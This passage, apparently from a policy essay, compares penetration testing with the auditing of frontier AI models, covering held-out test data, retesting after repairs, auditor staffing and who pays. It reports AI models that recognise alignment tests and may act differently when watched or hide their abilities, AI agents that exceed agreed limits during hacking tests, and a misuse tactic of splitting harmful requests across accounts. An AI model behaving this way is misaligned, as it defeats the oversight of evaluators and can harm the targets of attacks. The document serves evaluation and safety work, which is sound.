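An evaluator who keeps improving the set-up can make the opposite mistake and fit it too closely to the test questions. The International Network recommends setting aside two to five questions for exploration, using 70–80% to improve the set-up, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls failing to separate these groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes. But a test of a hundred questions then leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score. On 25 questions, a model that would get half right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 30%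 to 70%. The network accepts that the number of questions matters more than the percentages, so evaluators with a short test may need to write more questions.

Both documents also recommend that evaluators read what the model did. A model can score poorly because it refused a task it could do, or because a missing file made the task impossible. It can also score well by finding the answers online. Software can search thousands of transcripts for such problems, but the network wants people to check a sample of the software's judgements.

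### Models that recognise a test

When the Bank of England's scheme tests a bank, most of the bank's staff don't know about the test, because people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. AI models may too, and it is harder to keep a test secret from them.

OpenAI's playbook describes an experiment in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly: a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples, which lacked the incentive.

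The scores are some evidence that GPT-5.5 wasn't hiding its abilities, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model that suspects its honesty is being tested may answer honestly for that reason. Discarding the samples in which the model voiced suspicion wouldn't solve the problem. The International Network points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and there is no established way to measure this yet.

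Apollo could look for these signs only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning. An outsider who saw only the final answers would have reported the high scores without the warning. More realistic tests would also help, but the more closely a simulated company resembles a real one, the harder it is for an agent to notice that it has left the simulation.

### Keeping a test within its limits

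A penetration tester agrees with the client on what to attack, and can stop and ask if something looks wrong. When an evaluator tests an AI agent's hacking ability, the agent does the attacking and might not stay within the agreed limits, as the incidents at Irregular showed. The evaluator therefore has to build the limits into the test environment and check that they work.

The International Network advises evaluators to isolate agents and disconnect them from the internet unless the test needs it. Disconnecting them also makes the score more reliable, because the agents can't look up the answers. Hurel and colleagues propose that contracts set a deadline, in hours, for telling the developer about any ability that could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes.

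Some tests are risky even if no agent escapes. The questions and correct answers in biosecurity tests may contain information that would help someone build a weapon. Evaluators can't publish them for other experts to criticise, so mistakes may go uncorrected for longer.

Testing how well a developer catches misuse is also difficult because it usually means breaking the developer's terms of use. A criminal might divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them from several accounts, and a tester has to do the same, without special treatment, to find out whether the developer would notice. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who do this responsibly. A developer could also let a senior manager authorise the test without telling the staff who monitor accounts, as banks do.

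### Checking a repair

After a penetration test, the client's engineers change the faulty code or settings and the testers try the attack again, sometimes over several rounds. The testers can often also read the new code to see whether it removes the cause or only blocks one version of the attack.

Engineers can repair the software around an AI model in much the same way. If a chatbot's filter stops running after the thirtieth message, an engineer can correct the code and a tester can send a thirty-first message to check the fix. OpenAI's configuration errors in ChatGPT Agent were of this kind.

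A fix made by retraining a model is harder to check than a software patch. Retraining can change a vast number of weights, and nobody can read those changes as they would read a few lines of code. If an old jailbreak no longer works, the model may have become safer, or it may only have learned to refuse that wording.

Evaluators can better judge whether a repair works if they keep some examples back from the developer. Suppose they find 60 prompts that get past a model's safeguards, give 40 to the developer and keep 20. After retraining, 2 of the 40 (5%) still work, but so do 12 of the other 20 (60%), so the retraining has mostly taught the model to recognise the examples the developer saw. If both rates had fallen to 5%, the evaluators would have good reason to think that the repair worked against that kind of attack. They would still need to repeat their other tests, in case the retraining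 had made the model worse at something else.

A developer needs examples of a fault to repair it by retraining. This partly conflicts with a rule that Brundage and colleagues propose, that developers should promise not to train on test material without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest hiding recognisable markers in tests, so that evaluators can later detect whether a model has seen them. Both are good protections for a test that someone wants to reuse, but each round of repairs uses up some of the evaluator's material. To check a repair, the evaluator also needs access to the version that customers will get, which the AI Security Institute did not have when it tried to confirm OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5.

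### Finding enough testers

Ordinary penetration testing is an established industry, whereas METR and Apollo, two of the organisations that evaluate frontier models, are small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. They thought that outside organisations could not meet the demand if every frontier developer wanted the most thorough kind of audit. Broad coverage at lower assurance levels seemed achievable to them if auditors recruited from related fields. Penetration testers could examine developers' servers, and academics could do technical work after some extra training.

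Many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that build them, and private shares can be hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. People who had recently left a developer could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

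More testers won't help much if developers give them only days or weeks with a model. With so little time, a new evaluator will probably start with automated tests. Free software such as Inspect and Moonshot already includes many of these, and the International Network wrote its guidance partly for newcomers. The number of evaluators may therefore grow fastest in automated testing, which is the least likely to uncover a failure nobody has thought of.

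### Who loses when a tester misses something

AI developers would suffer much of the damage if someone stole their model weights, so they have a good reason to pay for a demanding test of their own security. They have less reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help a stranger attack a hospital or make a weapon. The developer might lose customers or face a lawsuit, but the victims would bear most of the harm, as bank customers may when a card terminal is insecure. The harm from a frontier model could also be far greater than the developer could pay for.

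Business customers could pay for some of the testing. A hospital that uses a model for medical advice has a reason to want that advice tested thoroughly, since bad advice would hurt the hospital, but it has no special reason to pay for testing whether the model could help other users with biological weapons. Governments have a stronger reason to care about such dangers because they are responsible for public safety. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make frontier AI audits a condition of their contracts, and to require developers that sell to them to have explicit insurance for AI risks.

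Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators might refuse to test the most dangerous models if missing a problem made them liable for damages far larger than their fees.

### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from security auditing | Condition it needs | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a company's servers and accounts as a criminal would | Ordinary computer systems | Fully | AI developers have the same kinds of systems as other technology companies |
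| Add a team with different skills | Enough access and time for the new team | Fully | Outsiders have found flaws in AI products that developers missed |
| Rely on a tester's other clients to keep it honest | No client supplies a large share of its income | Not at all, if it tests only frontier models | Four equal clients supply 25% each |
| Certify what is good enough | A settled standard | Partly | Standards exist for company security, but not for the dangers of models |
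| Rely on a result until the system changes | Repeatable tests and visible changes | Partly | Evaluators can repeat tests, but answers vary, models change without notice and some recognise a test |
| Test again after a repair | A repair that testers can check | Partly | They can check filters and settings directly, but can only sample the effects of retraining |
| Let testers attack with permission | Limits that hold during the test | Partly | An AI agent may ignore the limits, so the environment has to enforce them |
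| Test every company regularly | Enough qualified testers | Partly | There may be enough for basic audits, but not for the most thorough ones |
| Trust clients to pay for demanding private tests | The client bears the loss from a missed failure | Partly | Developers suffer from stolen models, but the public would bear most of the harm from misuse |
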